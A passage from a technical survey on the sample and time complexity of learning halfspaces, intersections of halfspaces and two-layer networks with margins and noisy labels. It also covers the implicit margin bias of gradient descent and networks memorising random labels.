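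*Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues, January 2025) independently presented, in the same month, an algorithm that needs the same number of examples. The algorithm divides by |⟨w, x⟩| + γ but is otherwise very similar. The best earlier bound was 1/(γ⁴ε³), because older methods had to examine regions that might contain only a fraction ε of the data. At γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the number of examples falls from 10^13 to 10^8. Efficient learners therefore need no more examples for Massart noise than for random flips, up to logarithmic factors, although the guarantee is weaker when opt is below η.

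When the inputs are Gaussian, learners are no longer limited to error η. According to *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026), a polynomial-time learner exists if the boundary passes through the origin. For other boundaries, the running time is d^Θ(log(1/ε)), with a matching lower bound for statistical query algorithms.

### Targets that drift

The gap between 1/ε and 1/ε² matters more when old examples go out of date. *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) allows the distribution of examples to change by up to Δ in total variation distance each round. A learner that uses the last W examples has an error of about WΔ from the drift, plus a sampling error.

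If we ignore γ, the sampling error is about 1/W in principle, but about 1/√W for a learner that needs 1/ε² examples. Balancing the two sources of error gives an excess error of about √Δ in the first case and Δ^(1/3) in the second. At Δ = 10⁻⁶, the excess error is about 0.001 using the last 1,000 examples in the first case, and about 0.01 using the last 10,000 in the second.

Ma and colleagues' algorithm uses nearly the same reweighted gradient and achieves noisy error η + Δ^(1/3)/γ, up to logarithms. They also proved that low-degree tests cannot improve on the exponent 1/3, even when the flips are random. In their hard instances, every true label is positive until a small negative region starts growing in a secret direction. These instances are hard because the flips again hide a rare class.

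### Adversarial flips

In the hardest case, an adversary chooses which labels to reverse. Even a learner with unlimited computing time then needs about 1/(γ²ε²) examples, but that is no more than efficient learners already need for random flips. With adversarial flips, however, Guruswami and Raghavendra's hardness result implies that even finding a halfspace that barely beats guessing can be NP-hard. Random flips are unrelated to the inputs, so the problem can still be solved in polynomial time when they reverse 30% of the labels.

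Guruswami and Raghavendra's result concerns proper learners on arbitrary data. Ma and colleagues cite a later result by Daniely that, under a complexity assumption, rules out polynomial-time agnostic learners even when the data has a margin. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) gives cryptographic evidence that the problem is hard even when the inputs are Gaussian and the boundary passes through the origin.

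Allowing a larger error can make learning faster. In *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube*, Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025) give an algorithm for inputs that are uniformly random lists of signs. It runs in time polynomial in d and 1/ε, whereas earlier algorithms with comparable accuracy took time exponential in a power of 1/ε. However, its error is of order opt^(1/25) + ε, so opt would have to be around 10⁻²⁵ to guarantee an error near 0.1. They say it may be possible to improve the exponent.

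Suppose an adversary can replace a fraction η of the examples, inputs included. If one input makes up a share 2η of the data and the adversary flips the label on half of its copies, the learner sees both labels equally often. Any fixed prediction for that input may then be wrong on the whole share 2η, while a coin toss is wrong on only η in expectation. Blanc showed that randomised classifiers can always reach clean error η + ε, but did not give an efficient algorithm. *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives one for well-behaved input distributions from which the learner can draw clean unlabelled examples. For halfspaces with Gaussian inputs, the algorithm takes time d^Õ(1/ε²), which is polynomial only for fixed ε.

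A margin can make learning possible even against this adversary if the data also form tight clusters. Adhikari and Zeng (2026), in *Efficient and Noise-Tolerant PAC Learning of Multiclass Linear Classifiers*, cluster the examples, discard those whose label differs from the majority in their cluster, and minimise the hinge loss on the rest. This reaches clean error ε in polynomial time, and the share of corrupted examples it tolerates does not shrink with ε. But the conditions are strict. With two classes, the adversary may corrupt at most one example in 16,384. For ε = 0.01, the margin must be more than 113 times the largest standard deviation of a cluster in any direction, or about 50 times if the clusters have log-concave distributions, such as Gaussians.

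## How running time grows as the margin shrinks

BoostNet's running time is exponential in 1/γ, so it is polynomial only while the margin γ stays constant. In many problems, such as the parity of all d bits, γ shrinks as the number of inputs d grows, and the running time becomes exponential in a power of d. Proposition 2 of Zhang and colleagues shows that, under a cryptographic assumption, no learner for two-layer networks with B = 2 runs in time polynomial in all of d, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/γ.

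### Turning an intersection of halfspaces into a network

An intersection of k halfspaces labels an input positive if all k halfspaces accept it, and negative otherwise. In Proposition 2, the inputs are lists of d signs, and each halfspace accepts x if ⟨w, x⟩ is greater than b. The entries of w and the threshold b are integers of at most polynomial size. So ⟨w, x⟩ − b is also an integer, and ⟨w, x⟩ − b − ½ has absolute value at least ½.

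Let σ clip its input to the range from −1 to 1. Each halfspace becomes one hidden unit,

g(x) = σ(c(⟨w, x⟩ − b − ½) + 1),

where c is a small positive number. If the halfspace accepts x, the sum inside σ is above 1 and the unit outputs exactly 1. If it rejects x, the output is at most 1 − c/2. The network

f = g_1 + … + g_k − k + c/4

therefore equals c/4 when every halfspace accepts and is at most −c/4 when any of them rejects. Clipping is essential here, because it stops a halfspace that accepts x by a wide margin from outvoting one that rejects it.

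Meeting the norm bounds then reduces the margin. With inputs rescaled to length 1, a first-layer weight vector has length at most 2 if c is at most 1/√((d + 1)(‖w‖² + (b + ½)²)). The top-layer weights add up to about 2k, so dividing them by k reduces the total to B = 2 and leaves a margin of γ = c/(4k). For example, with d = 100 input coordinates and k = 10 halfspaces, each of which accepts x if more than half of ten chosen signs are positive, c is 0.031 and γ is 0.00078. In general, γ falls like a power of 1/d.

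A learner that was polynomial in 1/γ would thus learn these intersections in time polynomial in d. Klivans and Sherstov proved that such a learner would break lattice-based cryptography. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the result for intersections of d^a halfspaces, for any constant a > 0. Anyone with the public key can encrypt random bits to produce as many ciphertexts as they like, each labelled with the bit it hides. For these cryptosystems, an intersection of halfspaces can decrypt a suitably rewritten ciphertext, so a learner trained on the labelled examples could decrypt new ciphertexts without the secret key. Its predictor could take any form, so the result also rules out improper learners.

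### Is exponential time necessary?

Zhang and colleagues describe their guarantee as "unimprovable", but Proposition 2 excludes only polynomial dependence on 1/γ. A running time of d^(log(1/γ)), for example, would be consistent with the proposition.

When γ is small, BoostNet is easy to improve by replacing its random restarts with a grid search. In the example with ten halfspaces, the number of restarts that Theorem 2 requires has more than 70 billion digits. The example has only 102 inputs, including two constants, and a grid of about 10^440 weight vectors contains one that is accurate enough for the weak learner. For two-layer targets, the exponent is about d·log(1/γ) for a grid search and about 1/γ² for random restarts.

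How running time grows with 1/γ also depends on the activation. Proposition 2 covers clipping and the ReLU, but not erf. For erf networks of fixed depth and weight bound, the kernel learner that Zhang and colleagues use for data with flipped labels takes time polynomial in 1/γ, because γ affects only the slope of its loss. The running time becomes exponential in 1/γ again when BoostNet converts the kernel classifier into a network.

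For clipped networks, another result by Klivans and Sherstov gives stronger evidence than Proposition 2. They proved that statistical query algorithms need about 2^√d time, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, to learn √d halfspaces with small whole-number weights. In the construction above, these targets have a margin of about 1/d^C for some constant C. A statistical query learner that is polynomial in d at every fixed γ must therefore take time exponential in about (1/γ)^(1/(2C)). Some exponential dependence is unavoidable for this kind of algorithm, although the power of 1/γ in the lower bound is smaller than BoostNet's.

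A lower bound by Gottlieb and colleagues came much closer to 1/γ², with an exponent of nearly k/(16γ²) for learners that must output an intersection of halfspaces. The bound assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so it lost its basis when OpenAI refuted that hypothesis.

### Upper bounds for many halfspaces

Papers on intersections of halfspaces usually define the margin directly in terms of the halfspaces. Inputs and weight vectors have length at most 1, and every negative example lies outside some halfspace by at least γ. In the example above, this margin is 0.016, about 20 times the network's margin.

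In *Tight Bounds for Learning Polyhedra with a Margin*, Patel and Vempala (2026) compare their algorithm with earlier ones by Klivans and Servedio, by Gottlieb and colleagues, and by Goel and Klivans. The table gives the value of each bound for 10,000 inputs and 100 halfspaces, ignoring polynomial factors and constants in the exponents.

| Algorithm | Running time | γ = 0.01 | γ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
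| Klivans and Servedio, first bound | (k/γ)^(k log(1/γ)) | 10^1,842 | 10^5,526 |
| Klivans and Servedio, second bound | (log(k)/γ)^(√(1/γ) log k) | 10^123 | 10^2,147 |
| Gottlieb and colleagues | (k/γ)^(1/γ²) | 10^40,000 | 10^600,000,000 |
| Goel and Klivans | k^(1/γ) | 10^200 | 10^20,000 |
| Patel and Vempala | exp(√(d log(1/γ) log k)) | 10^200 | 10^283 |

None of these running times is practical. But when k and 1/γ are polynomial in d, all the earlier bounds can be exponential in d, whereas the new exponent is only about √d times a logarithm. Klivans and Servedio define the margin more strictly, so a margin of γ in their sense guarantees a margin of only γ²/2 in the sense used here. This hardly affects the comparison, because squaring γ raises Patel and Vempala's exponent by a factor of only √2.

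### A random halfspace as a weak learner

A positive example lies in all k halfspaces, while a negative example lies outside at least one. The label does not show which one, a difficulty known as the credit assignment problem. Patel and Vempala get around it by guessing that a whole batch of negative examples lies outside the same halfspace. Their weak learner has four steps.

1. Draw a small number M₋ of negative examples and a very large number M₊ of positive ones.
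2. Consider the set H of all weight vectors of length at most 1 whose halfspaces accept every sampled positive example and reject every sampled negative one.
3. Pick a vector from H uniformly at random. H is convex, so known algorithms can do this in polynomial time.
4. Predict "negative" wherever the chosen halfspace rejects, and toss a coin everywhere else.

One of the k target halfspaces must reject at least 1/k of all negative examples. With probability at least k^(−M₋), it rejects every negative example in the sample. In that case, H contains the halfspace's weight vector and, because of the margin, nearby vectors too. Together, these vectors fill at least about a γ^d fraction of the unit ball's volume.

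H may also contain useless vectors, whose halfspaces reject almost nothing. Every vector in H accepts M₊ positive examples, so its halfspace very probably rejects at most a fraction of about 100·d·log(M₊)/M₊ of all positive examples. A vector is called good if its halfspace rejects at least five times that fraction of the negative examples. If the two classes are equally common, most of the inputs that a good halfspace rejects are negative, which is enough for a weak learner.

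A bad vector is in H only if its halfspace rejects all M₋ sampled negative examples. It rejects each one with probability at most q = 500·k·d·log(M₊)/M₊, so the bad vectors in H fill on average at most a fraction q^(M₋) of the ball. Good vectors make up most of H once this fraction is well below γ^d, which happens when M₋ · log(M₊) is somewhat larger than d · log(1/γ).

Drawing more negative examples reduces the number of positive examples the learner needs, but makes the guess in the first step less likely to succeed. When the number of negative examples, M₋, is about √(d log(1/γ)/log k), the number of positive examples and the number of guesses needed are both about exp(√(d log(1/γ) log k)). For 10,000 inputs, 100 halfspaces and γ = 0.0001, the learner draws 141 negative examples and about 10^283 positive ones, and the guaranteed probability that a guess succeeds is about 1 in 10^283.

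The resulting weak predictor also does better than random guessing by only about one part in 10^283. Boosting takes time polynomial in the inverse of that advantage, so the total running time has the same form, with a larger constant in the exponent.

A second version of the algorithm allows some points to lie near the boundary, as Gaussian inputs do. Its error is at most ε plus the share of the data that is negative but within γ of being accepted. Whenever it finds a halfspace whose rejected points are almost all negative, it permanently labels the rejected region negative and continues with the remaining points. It outputs an intersection of halfspaces, usually many more than k.

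### How close the lower bounds are

With √d halfspaces and a margin of 1/poly(d), the exponent in Patel and Vempala's running time matches Klivans and Sherstov's statistical query lower bound up to logarithmic factors. *Improved Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces* (Tiegel, 2026) gives a cryptographic lower bound of d^(Ω(k/log k)) for k halfspaces, with k up to √d. At k = √d this is again about 2^√d, so the match is similar.

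For fewer halfspaces, the cryptographic bound is far below the algorithm's running time. At k = 10, the bound is only a fixed power of d, while the algorithm's exponent is still about √d. Known hardness results require k to grow with d, though it can grow very slowly. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (Vardi, 2026) cites a result by Daniely and Vardi on DNF formulas ("or"s of "and"s). Under an assumption about pseudorandom generators, these formulas are hard to learn once the number of terms grows with d at all. Negating a formula with k terms gives an intersection of k halfspaces, so the result also applies to these intersections.

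Vardi's own result assumes that learning with errors, the lattice-related problem mentioned earlier, takes exponential time. Under this assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn intersections of up to 2^s halfspaces that each depend on at most s of the d input bits, if s grows faster than log log d · log log log d. When s grows only slightly faster than this, Zhang and colleagues' construction gives a margin only slightly smaller than 1/√d, which is roughly the largest margin possible even for the easy task of copying one input bit.

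Vardi's assumption concerns unstructured learning with errors, not the structured versions that Anthropic's quantum attack targets.

### Two halfspaces

No comparable hardness result exists for a constant number of halfspaces, and whether even two can be learned in polynomial time is an open question. Klivans and Servedio's algorithm learns two halfspaces with margin γ in time d^(O(log(1/γ))) by fitting a polynomial of degree about log(1/γ) and taking its sign. At γ = 1/d, this is slower than polynomial time but much faster than 2^√d, so Patel and Vempala's algorithm does not improve on it. The fitted polynomial has so many terms at this margin that even evaluating it on one input takes more than polynomial time.

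Diakonikolas, Ma and colleagues (2025) state in *Learning Intersections of Two Margin Halfspaces under Factorizable Distributions* that proper learning is computationally hard even with a margin, because it is hard to output an intersection of any constant number of halfspaces that beats guessing. They list improper learning in time polynomial in d, 1/γ and 1/ε as an open problem.

*Learning Functions of Halfspaces* (Alman, Patel and Servedio, 2026) gave the first algorithm that needs no margin and runs faster than 2^(Ω(d)). Its running time is 2^√d, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. The algorithm first transforms the data so that a reasonable share of the points is at least about 1/√d from the first halfspace's boundary. It then draws random directions until one leans towards that halfspace's weight vector, and keeps only the points far along this direction. If enough points lie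 well inside the first halfspace, that halfspace accepts nearly all the remaining points, so their labels depend only on the second halfspace, which linear programming can find.

*Beyond Multi-Index Models* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, November 2026) still described polynomial-time learning of two halfspaces on arbitrary data as an open problem.

### When the relevant directions are independent of the rest

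Diakonikolas, Ma and colleagues solve the two-halfspace problem under the extra condition that the input distribution is factorizable. The label depends only on the component of x in the plane spanned by the two weight vectors. A distribution is factorizable if this component is independent of the component perpendicular to the plane. Each component may otherwise have any distribution that respects the margin. Gaussian inputs are factorizable, as are many others.

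The algorithm looks for a direction close to the plane. It begins by comparing the first three moments of the positive and negative examples, meaning the averages of their coordinates and of products of two or three coordinates.

If the moments differ, the algorithm searches for a direction u in which the average of (u·x)^m differs most between the classes, for some m up to 3. Independence guarantees that the local optima lie in the plane, and gradient descent gets close enough to one of them.

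If the moments nearly match, the labels give little help. But Diakonikolas, Ma and colleagues prove that in this case, once the data are centred, the inputs' own third moments within the plane must be far from zero. The algorithm multiplies the full table of third moments by a random vector to get a matrix. With reasonable probability, one of the matrix's eigenvectors lies close to the plane.

Once it has such a direction, the algorithm cuts the space into thin bands perpendicular to it. Within a band, one of the two relevant coordinates is almost fixed, so the problem is nearly one-dimensional. Two halfspaces cut an interval out of a line, which the sign of a quadratic function can describe. Fitting a quadratic in a suitable band therefore gives a weak learner, and AdaBoost combines weak learners into an accurate classifier. The total time is polynomial in d, 1/γ and 1/ε.

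The second case has to use averages that ignore the labels. Kearns's correction for flipped labels splits each query into a part without the label and a part of the form y·h(x). Diakonikolas, Ma and colleagues proved that algorithms restricted to averages of y·h(x) need about d^(log(1/γ)) time, even on factorizable data. Their algorithm can work with general statistical queries, so by Kearns's theorem a version of it also tolerates randomly flipped labels.

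### Gaussian inputs instead of a margin

A margin assumption requires inputs to lie some distance from the target's decision boundary but otherwise allows almost any input distribution. Much of the recent work on learning networks instead assumes a specific input distribution, usually Gaussian, and allows points arbitrarily close to the boundary.

Gaussian inputs make intersections of k halfspaces much easier to learn. The averages of y·x and y·(xxᵀ − I) are zero in every direction that does not affect the label, so the learner can estimate them to find a subspace of about k dimensions that contains nearly everything relevant to the label, then search it exhaustively. This takes time d^O(1) · (k/ε)^O(k²), which is polynomial for two halfspaces, and requires no margin. *Beyond Multi-Index Models* extends this approach to k quadratic inequalities. The running time rises to d^O(k) · 2^(O(log³(1/ε)))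 for fixed k, and a lower bound of d^Ω(k) for statistical query algorithms shows that their exponent of d has to grow with k.

The Gaussian assumption is hard to relax. *Robust Learning of Multi-Index Models under Logconcave Distributions via Weak Partial Learners* (2026) lists as an open problem whether any algorithm for two halfspaces is faster than fitting a polynomial to the labels when the inputs follow a log-concave distribution, a broader family that includes Gaussians.

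For networks, the main advance is *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time* (Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2026). The learner must approximate a real-valued sum of k ReLU units with positive coefficients, with small mean squared error. With Gaussian inputs, the paper's algorithm takes time polynomial in d, k and 1/ε. It requires no bound on the weights and no minimum angle between the hidden units' weight vectors. Two earlier bounds contain the terms (k/ε)^(k²) and (k/ε)^(log² k), which are about 10^30,000 and 10^64 for k = 100 and ε = 0.1.

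A ReLU outputs z/2 + |z|/2, so the algorithm first subtracts a linear function to leave a sum of absolute values |⟨w_i, x⟩|. High-order moments of this sum, combined with a random probe vector u, give a matrix in which hidden direction w_i has a weight proportional to |⟨w_i, u⟩|^(2p). If u overlaps with one hidden direction 1.5 times as much as with any other, then at p = 10 that direction has over 3,000 times the weight of any other with the same coefficient. The matrix's leading eigenvector then points roughly along that direction.

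With real-valued probes, estimating these moments takes more than polynomial time. Probes with complex entries reduce the estimation error enough to avoid this. The estimates yield a list of rough directions, some of them useless. In each later round, the algorithm reduces the angle between every important hidden direction and its nearest candidate by a constant factor, then discards candidates that match nothing or duplicate others. Finally, a linear regression sets the coefficients.

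This method depends on positive coefficients, because contributions to the moments can cancel when the signs are mixed. Algorithms that use only correlations with the labels provably need more than polynomial time in the mixed-sign case. The new algorithm uses only these correlations, so it cannot be extended directly to that case.

Diakonikolas and colleagues also summarise hardness results for other networks with Gaussian inputs. For two hidden layers, there is statistical query and cryptographic evidence of hardness even when the labels contain no noise. For one hidden layer, cryptographic hardness is known when the units have thresholds and coefficients of both signs and the labels contain a little Gaussian noise. Without thresholds, nobody knows whether networks with coefficients of both signs can be learned in fully polynomial time. The best known running time is (dk/ε)^O(k), which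 is polynomial only when k, the number of hidden units, is fixed.

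## Gradient descent on data separable by a margin

BoostNet adds hidden units one at a time, whereas in practice people train all the weights of a network together by gradient descent. Gradient descent also has margin guarantees, but for a different kind of margin.

### The parity experiment of 2015

In the noisy parity experiment by Zhang and colleagues, BoostNet learned the five-bit parity but backpropagation failed. They used 25,000 points for training, 5,000 for validation and 20,000 for testing. Both methods produced two-layer networks of tanh units, and the result for each method was the best of ten runs.

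Both methods succeeded on two-bit parity with a few hidden units. The backpropagation method was a conjugate gradient algorithm from 1993. Most networks today are trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of examples.

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) found that SGD does learn sparse parities. They trained 15 network designs, including ReLU networks with only ten hidden units, on parities of two, three and four bits out of 10, 20 and 30, with fresh examples at every step. For every combination of design, batch size, loss and type of random initialization, at least a fifth of the runs at some learning rate reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps. The experiments didn't include the 2015 task of five bits out of 50, but they rule out a general inability to learn parities.

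The signal is already present in the first gradient. Take a single ReLU unit whose weights all equal 1, and the loss −y·f(x). The average gradient for weight i has size

|E[y · x_i · 1(Σ_j x_j > 0)]|.

For a parity of k bits, y·x_i is the product of the other k − 1 bits if bit i belongs to the parity, and a product of k + 1 bits if it doesn't. The majority sign of the bits correlates more strongly with the shorter product, so the gradient is larger at the relevant weights. With 51 bits, the gradient is 0.056 at the relevant weights and 0.0011 at the others for a two-bit parity, and 0.0011 and 0.00007 for a four-bit parity. The number of examples needed to tell them apart is roughly the inverse square of the gap, or about 330 for two bits and 870,000 for four.

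When k is odd, all these correlations are zero at this starting point, because the products contain an even number of bits. Barak and colleagues' theorem for ReLU networks therefore covers only even k. It requires a width of about 2^k and batches of about d^k examples, which is polynomial in d for fixed k. With a constant flip rate, gradient descent on any network cannot avoid an exponent that grows with k, because gradients are averages over the data and the statistical query lower bound for parities applies.

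Accuracy is a poor guide to this progress. In most runs by Barak and colleagues, the error stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly, although the relevant weights had been growing throughout. For a simplified network, they proved that the error stays at or above 49% for nearly all of training. A result no better than guessing can therefore come from a run that stopped too early. When they reused a fixed training set much smaller than d^k, SGD with a penalty on the weights first memorised the examples and learned the parity only much later.

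### A margin for random features

Parities are a special case. The general guarantees for gradient descent start from a wide two-layer network with random weights,

f(x) = (1/√M) Σ a_s σ(⟨w_s, x⟩),

where M is the width, σ is the ReLU, each a_s is a fixed random sign and each w_s starts as a Gaussian vector. Changing w_s by a small vector u_s changes the output by a_s⟨u_s, x⟩/√M if unit s is active at x, and by nothing otherwise. As long as the weights move only a little, the network behaves like a linear classifier on a fixed set of features, which the random start determines. As M grows, the inner product between the features of two inputs approaches a fixed function, the neural tangent kernel.

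Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, assume that these features separate the data. More precisely, some rule v assigns to every possible starting vector z a correction v(z) of length at most 1, and every example satisfies

y · E_z[⟨v(z), x⟩ · 1(⟨z, x⟩ > 0)] ≥ γ_T.

I will be useful to have a name for γ_T: the tangent margin.

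 With inputs of length 1, gradient descent then reaches test error ε with probability at least 1 − δ under these conditions:

- The width is at least of order (ln(n/δ) + ln²(1/ε))/γ_T⁸.
- The number of examples n is about 1/(γ_T⁴ε²), up to logarithmic factors.
- The number of steps is about 1/(γ_T²ε), with a constant step size of at most 1.

Earlier results needed a width polynomial in n, 1/ε or 1/δ. About 1/(γ_T²ε) examples are enough for SGD that uses each example once, which matches the Perceptron's sample complexity for halfspaces.

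The proof also resembles the Perceptron's. Let V be the starting weights plus λ times the corrections, where λ is of order (√ln(n/δ) + ln(1/ε))/γ_T. With step size η, every step satisfies

η · loss(W_t) ≤ ‖W_t − V‖² − ‖W_(t+1) − V‖² + 2η · (loss of V on the current features).

When we add up these inequalities, all the squared distances cancel except the first and last, and the first is at most λ². Because of the margin, the loss of V is below ε/4. The average training loss over T steps is therefore at most λ²/(ηT) + ε/2, which equals ε after 2λ²/(ηε) steps. During these steps, no w_s moves further than 4λ/(γ_T√M). This distance is small in a wide network, so few units switch on or off at any input and the features barely change.

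The width is logarithmic in n, but the constants are large. For γ_T = 0.1, 10,000 examples and ε = δ = 0.05, the training-loss theorem requires about 6 × 10¹⁴ hidden units and 5.9 million steps. *Feature selection with gradient descent on two-layer networks in low-rotation regimes* (Telgarsky, 2022) reduced the width to order 1/γ_T², up to logarithmic factors, using a similar margin that allows both layers to move. At a margin of 0.1, about 170 million hidden units and 5.1 million examples are enough for SGD to reach a network with 5% test error at some step.

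### How the tangent margin differs from separability in N_m

A network in N_2 can put all its top-layer weight on a few well-chosen hidden units, whereas the tangent margin averages over random starting directions and limits how much each one can contribute. A data set can therefore have a reasonable margin for networks in N_2 but almost no tangent margin.

The parity of all d bits is an extreme example. We divide the bits by √(2d) and add a constant coordinate of 1/√2, so that inputs have length 1. The label alternates as the sum of the bits goes from −d to d in steps of 2. A ReLU network with d + 1 hidden units can compute a zigzag function of the sum that matches these labels, using one unit for each of the d − 1 bends and two for the first segment. If the hidden weight vectors have length 1 and the absolute top-layer weights add up to 1, the network has a margin of at least 1/(4d²). These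 are the weight bounds of N_2 with B = 1, although the ReLU is not odd.

The tangent margin is at most 2^(−(d+1)/2). This bound comes from the kernel matrix on all 2^d inputs, whose eigenvectors are the 2^d parities. Every diagonal entry is ½, so the eigenvalues average ½. The full parity has the smallest eigenvalue, which is therefore at most ½, and the squared tangent margin is at most that eigenvalue divided by 2^d. At d = 100, the network's margin is at least 0.000025, while the tangent margin is below 10⁻¹⁵.

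In this example, both margins shrink as d grows. But if B and γ are constants, separability by a two-layer network guarantees a tangent margin independent of d. This is because a polynomial whose degree depends only on B and γ approximates the activation closely enough to preserve half the margin. If the inputs include a constant coordinate, the tangent kernel can represent that polynomial of ⟨w, x⟩ with a norm independent of d.

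Like BoostNet, gradient descent on a wide ReLU network therefore learns such data in time polynomial in d and 1/ε, but with a constant that can be very large when γ is small. For the full parity, with γ = 1/(4d²), the tangent margin is at most 2^(−1/(4√γ)), so the required width grows exponentially in a power of 1/γ. The trained network also far exceeds the weight bounds of N_2, so this learner is improper.

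### Training keeps enlarging the margin

Gradient descent can move far from its random start. If training continues after the network fits every label, the weights keep growing and their direction can change. To compare margins at different points in training, we have to normalize for the size of the weights.

Suppose an m-layer ReLU network has no thresholds. Multiplying all its weights θ by c then multiplies its output by c^m. With ρ = ‖θ‖, the normalised margin is the smallest y_i f(x_i) divided by ρ^m. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, study a smoothed version,

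ln(1/ℓ)/ρ^m, where ℓ = Σ exp(−y_i f(x_i)).

They proved that under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, this quantity never decreases once ℓ is below 1. The argument has three steps.

1. Because of the scaling property, ρ · dρ/dt = m Σ exp(−y_i f(x_i)) · y_i f(x_i). Every y_i f(x_i) is at least ln(1/ℓ), so this is at least mℓ ln(1/ℓ).
2. The loss falls at a rate equal to the squared speed of the weights, which is at least (dρ/dt)².
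3. Dividing the second bound by ℓ ln(1/ℓ) and using the first shows that ln ln(1/ℓ) grows at least m times as fast as ln ρ. Their difference, ln ln(1/ℓ) − m ln ρ, is the logarithm of the smoothed margin.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the direction of a linear classifier's weights converges to that of the halfspace with the largest margin. For deeper networks, Lyu and Li show only that every limiting direction satisfies the first-order (KKT) conditions for maximizing the margin, and a direction that satisfies them can still be far from optimal.

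For two positive examples of length 1 whose directions are 160° apart, a single ReLU unit pointing halfway between them satisfies the conditions with a normalised margin of 0.087. Two units, each pointing at one example, give a margin of 0.25. On a similar data set, Telgarsky proved that gradient flow on a wide enough network ends with a larger margin than the single-unit solution. This improvement is not guaranteed in general. According to *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (2021), the limit may not be the global optimum even for one layer with the others held fixed.

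### Why there is no polynomial time bound for the best margin

Gradient descent can take very long to reach its limit, even where that limit is good. The smoothed and true normalised margins can differ by ln(n)/ρ^m. To bring this difference below a tenth of the smoothed margin, the loss has to fall to n^(−10). With a constant step size, the loss falls only slightly faster than 1/t, so reaching that level with 10,000 examples would take on the order of 10⁴⁰ steps.

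Larger steps help with this part of the problem. Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, for 10,000 passes through the data. The normalised margin reached about 0.00018 with a constant step size and 0.0012 when they increased the step size as the loss fell. But larger steps do not determine which limit the network approaches.

Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, studied gradient flow on two-layer networks with infinitely many hidden units whose starting weights cover every direction. If the flow converges in direction, it reaches the largest margin of any two-layer network with the same total weight. Their main theorem requires a smoother activation than the ReLU, such as the squared ReLU. They did not prove that the flow converges or bound how long it takes.

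They did obtain a rate for a simplified model in which each hidden unit keeps its starting direction and only its size changes. The margin approaches the best possible for those directions at a rate of about ln(t)/√t. But the directions must cover the sphere densely. Telgarsky's theorem for a similar model requires a width of at least (4/γ)^d, where γ is the best network's margin. For a two-bit parity on 50 bits, where γ is at least 0.05, this is about 10⁹⁵ hidden units.

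A better analysis cannot remove this obstacle for all data. If gradient descent always reached a fixed fraction of the best two-layer margin in time polynomial in n, d and 1/γ, then combining it with a margin bound on test error would give a learner that Proposition 2 of Zhang and colleagues rules out under its cryptographic assumption. Any polynomial bound on this time therefore has to assume more about the data than the margin.

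### What learned features can save

For the two-bit parity with inputs of length 1, the best network margin is at least 1/√(8d), while Telgarsky finds that the tangent margin is only of order 1/d. Margin bounds that shrink like 1/n then give sample sizes of about d/ε and d²/ε, respectively. Wei and colleagues proved the same gap between a penalised network and a kernel method. The table gives Telgarsky's 2022 comparison of the known guarantees, ignoring constants and logarithms.

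| Method | Width | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, Ji and Telgarsky | d⁸ | d²/ε |
| SGD, Telgarsky | d² | d²/ε |
| SGD in two phases, Barak and colleagues | constant | d⁴/ε² |
| Gradient flow with noise, Wei and colleagues | infinite | d/ε |
| Gradient flow, Chizat and Bach | infinite | d/ε |
| Gradient flow with fixed directions, Telgarsky | d^d | d/ε |

Every method in the table that needs only d/ε examples uses a network of infinite or exponential width. Wei and colleagues come closest to a time bound. They show that noisy gradient descent with a penalty on the weights takes a polynomial number of iterations on an infinitely wide network.

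Finite networks can benefit from learned features. In experiments with 1,000 hidden units, Chizat and Bach placed nine clusters on a grid in two coordinates, gave each cluster a random label, and filled the other coordinates with noise. Training both layers gave a lower test error than training only the output layer on random features. In a two-dimensional example with large starting weights, the network first approached the classifier with the largest tangent margin, then the one with the largest network margin.

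Stronger assumptions about the inputs let two recent polynomial-time algorithms find the relevant directions from moments of the data. These are the 2025 algorithm for two halfspaces under factorizable distributions and the 2026 algorithm for positive sums of ReLUs under Gaussian inputs, both described in the previous section. Neither trains a network by gradient descent on its classification loss, so neither gives the missing time bound for ordinary training.

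## Gradient-trained networks on flipped labels

The guarantees for gradient descent in the previous section assume correct labels. If noise flips some of them, a large network trained for long enough usually fits the flipped labels too. Zero training error then no longer means that the network has learned the true rule, so we have to judge it by how it labels new points.

### Memorising random labels

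Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested how well networks can memorise random labels. They gave every image in CIFAR-10 a random label from its ten classes and trained standard networks without changing any settings. A convolutional network with 1.65 million weights fitted all the random labels. It classified 9.8% of test images correctly, no better than guessing, while the same network trained on the true labels reached 86%. On ImageNet, a set of about a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.2% of the random labels. Fitting random labels took longer than fitting true ones, but only by a small constant factor.

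*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this was a puzzle. If these networks formed a simple class, they would have made training errors on the random labels. Because they fit those labels, their Rademacher complexity must be close to 1, so a bound based on it alone is useless. The margin bound for N_m avoids this problem because it covers only networks with bounded weights and a fixed margin on every training point.

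When Zhang, Bengio and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks again fitted the whole training set, but test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. Memorising the random labels therefore did harm, though the networks still learned something from the remaining correct ones.

### When wrong labels outnumber right ones

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added α randomly labelled images for each one.

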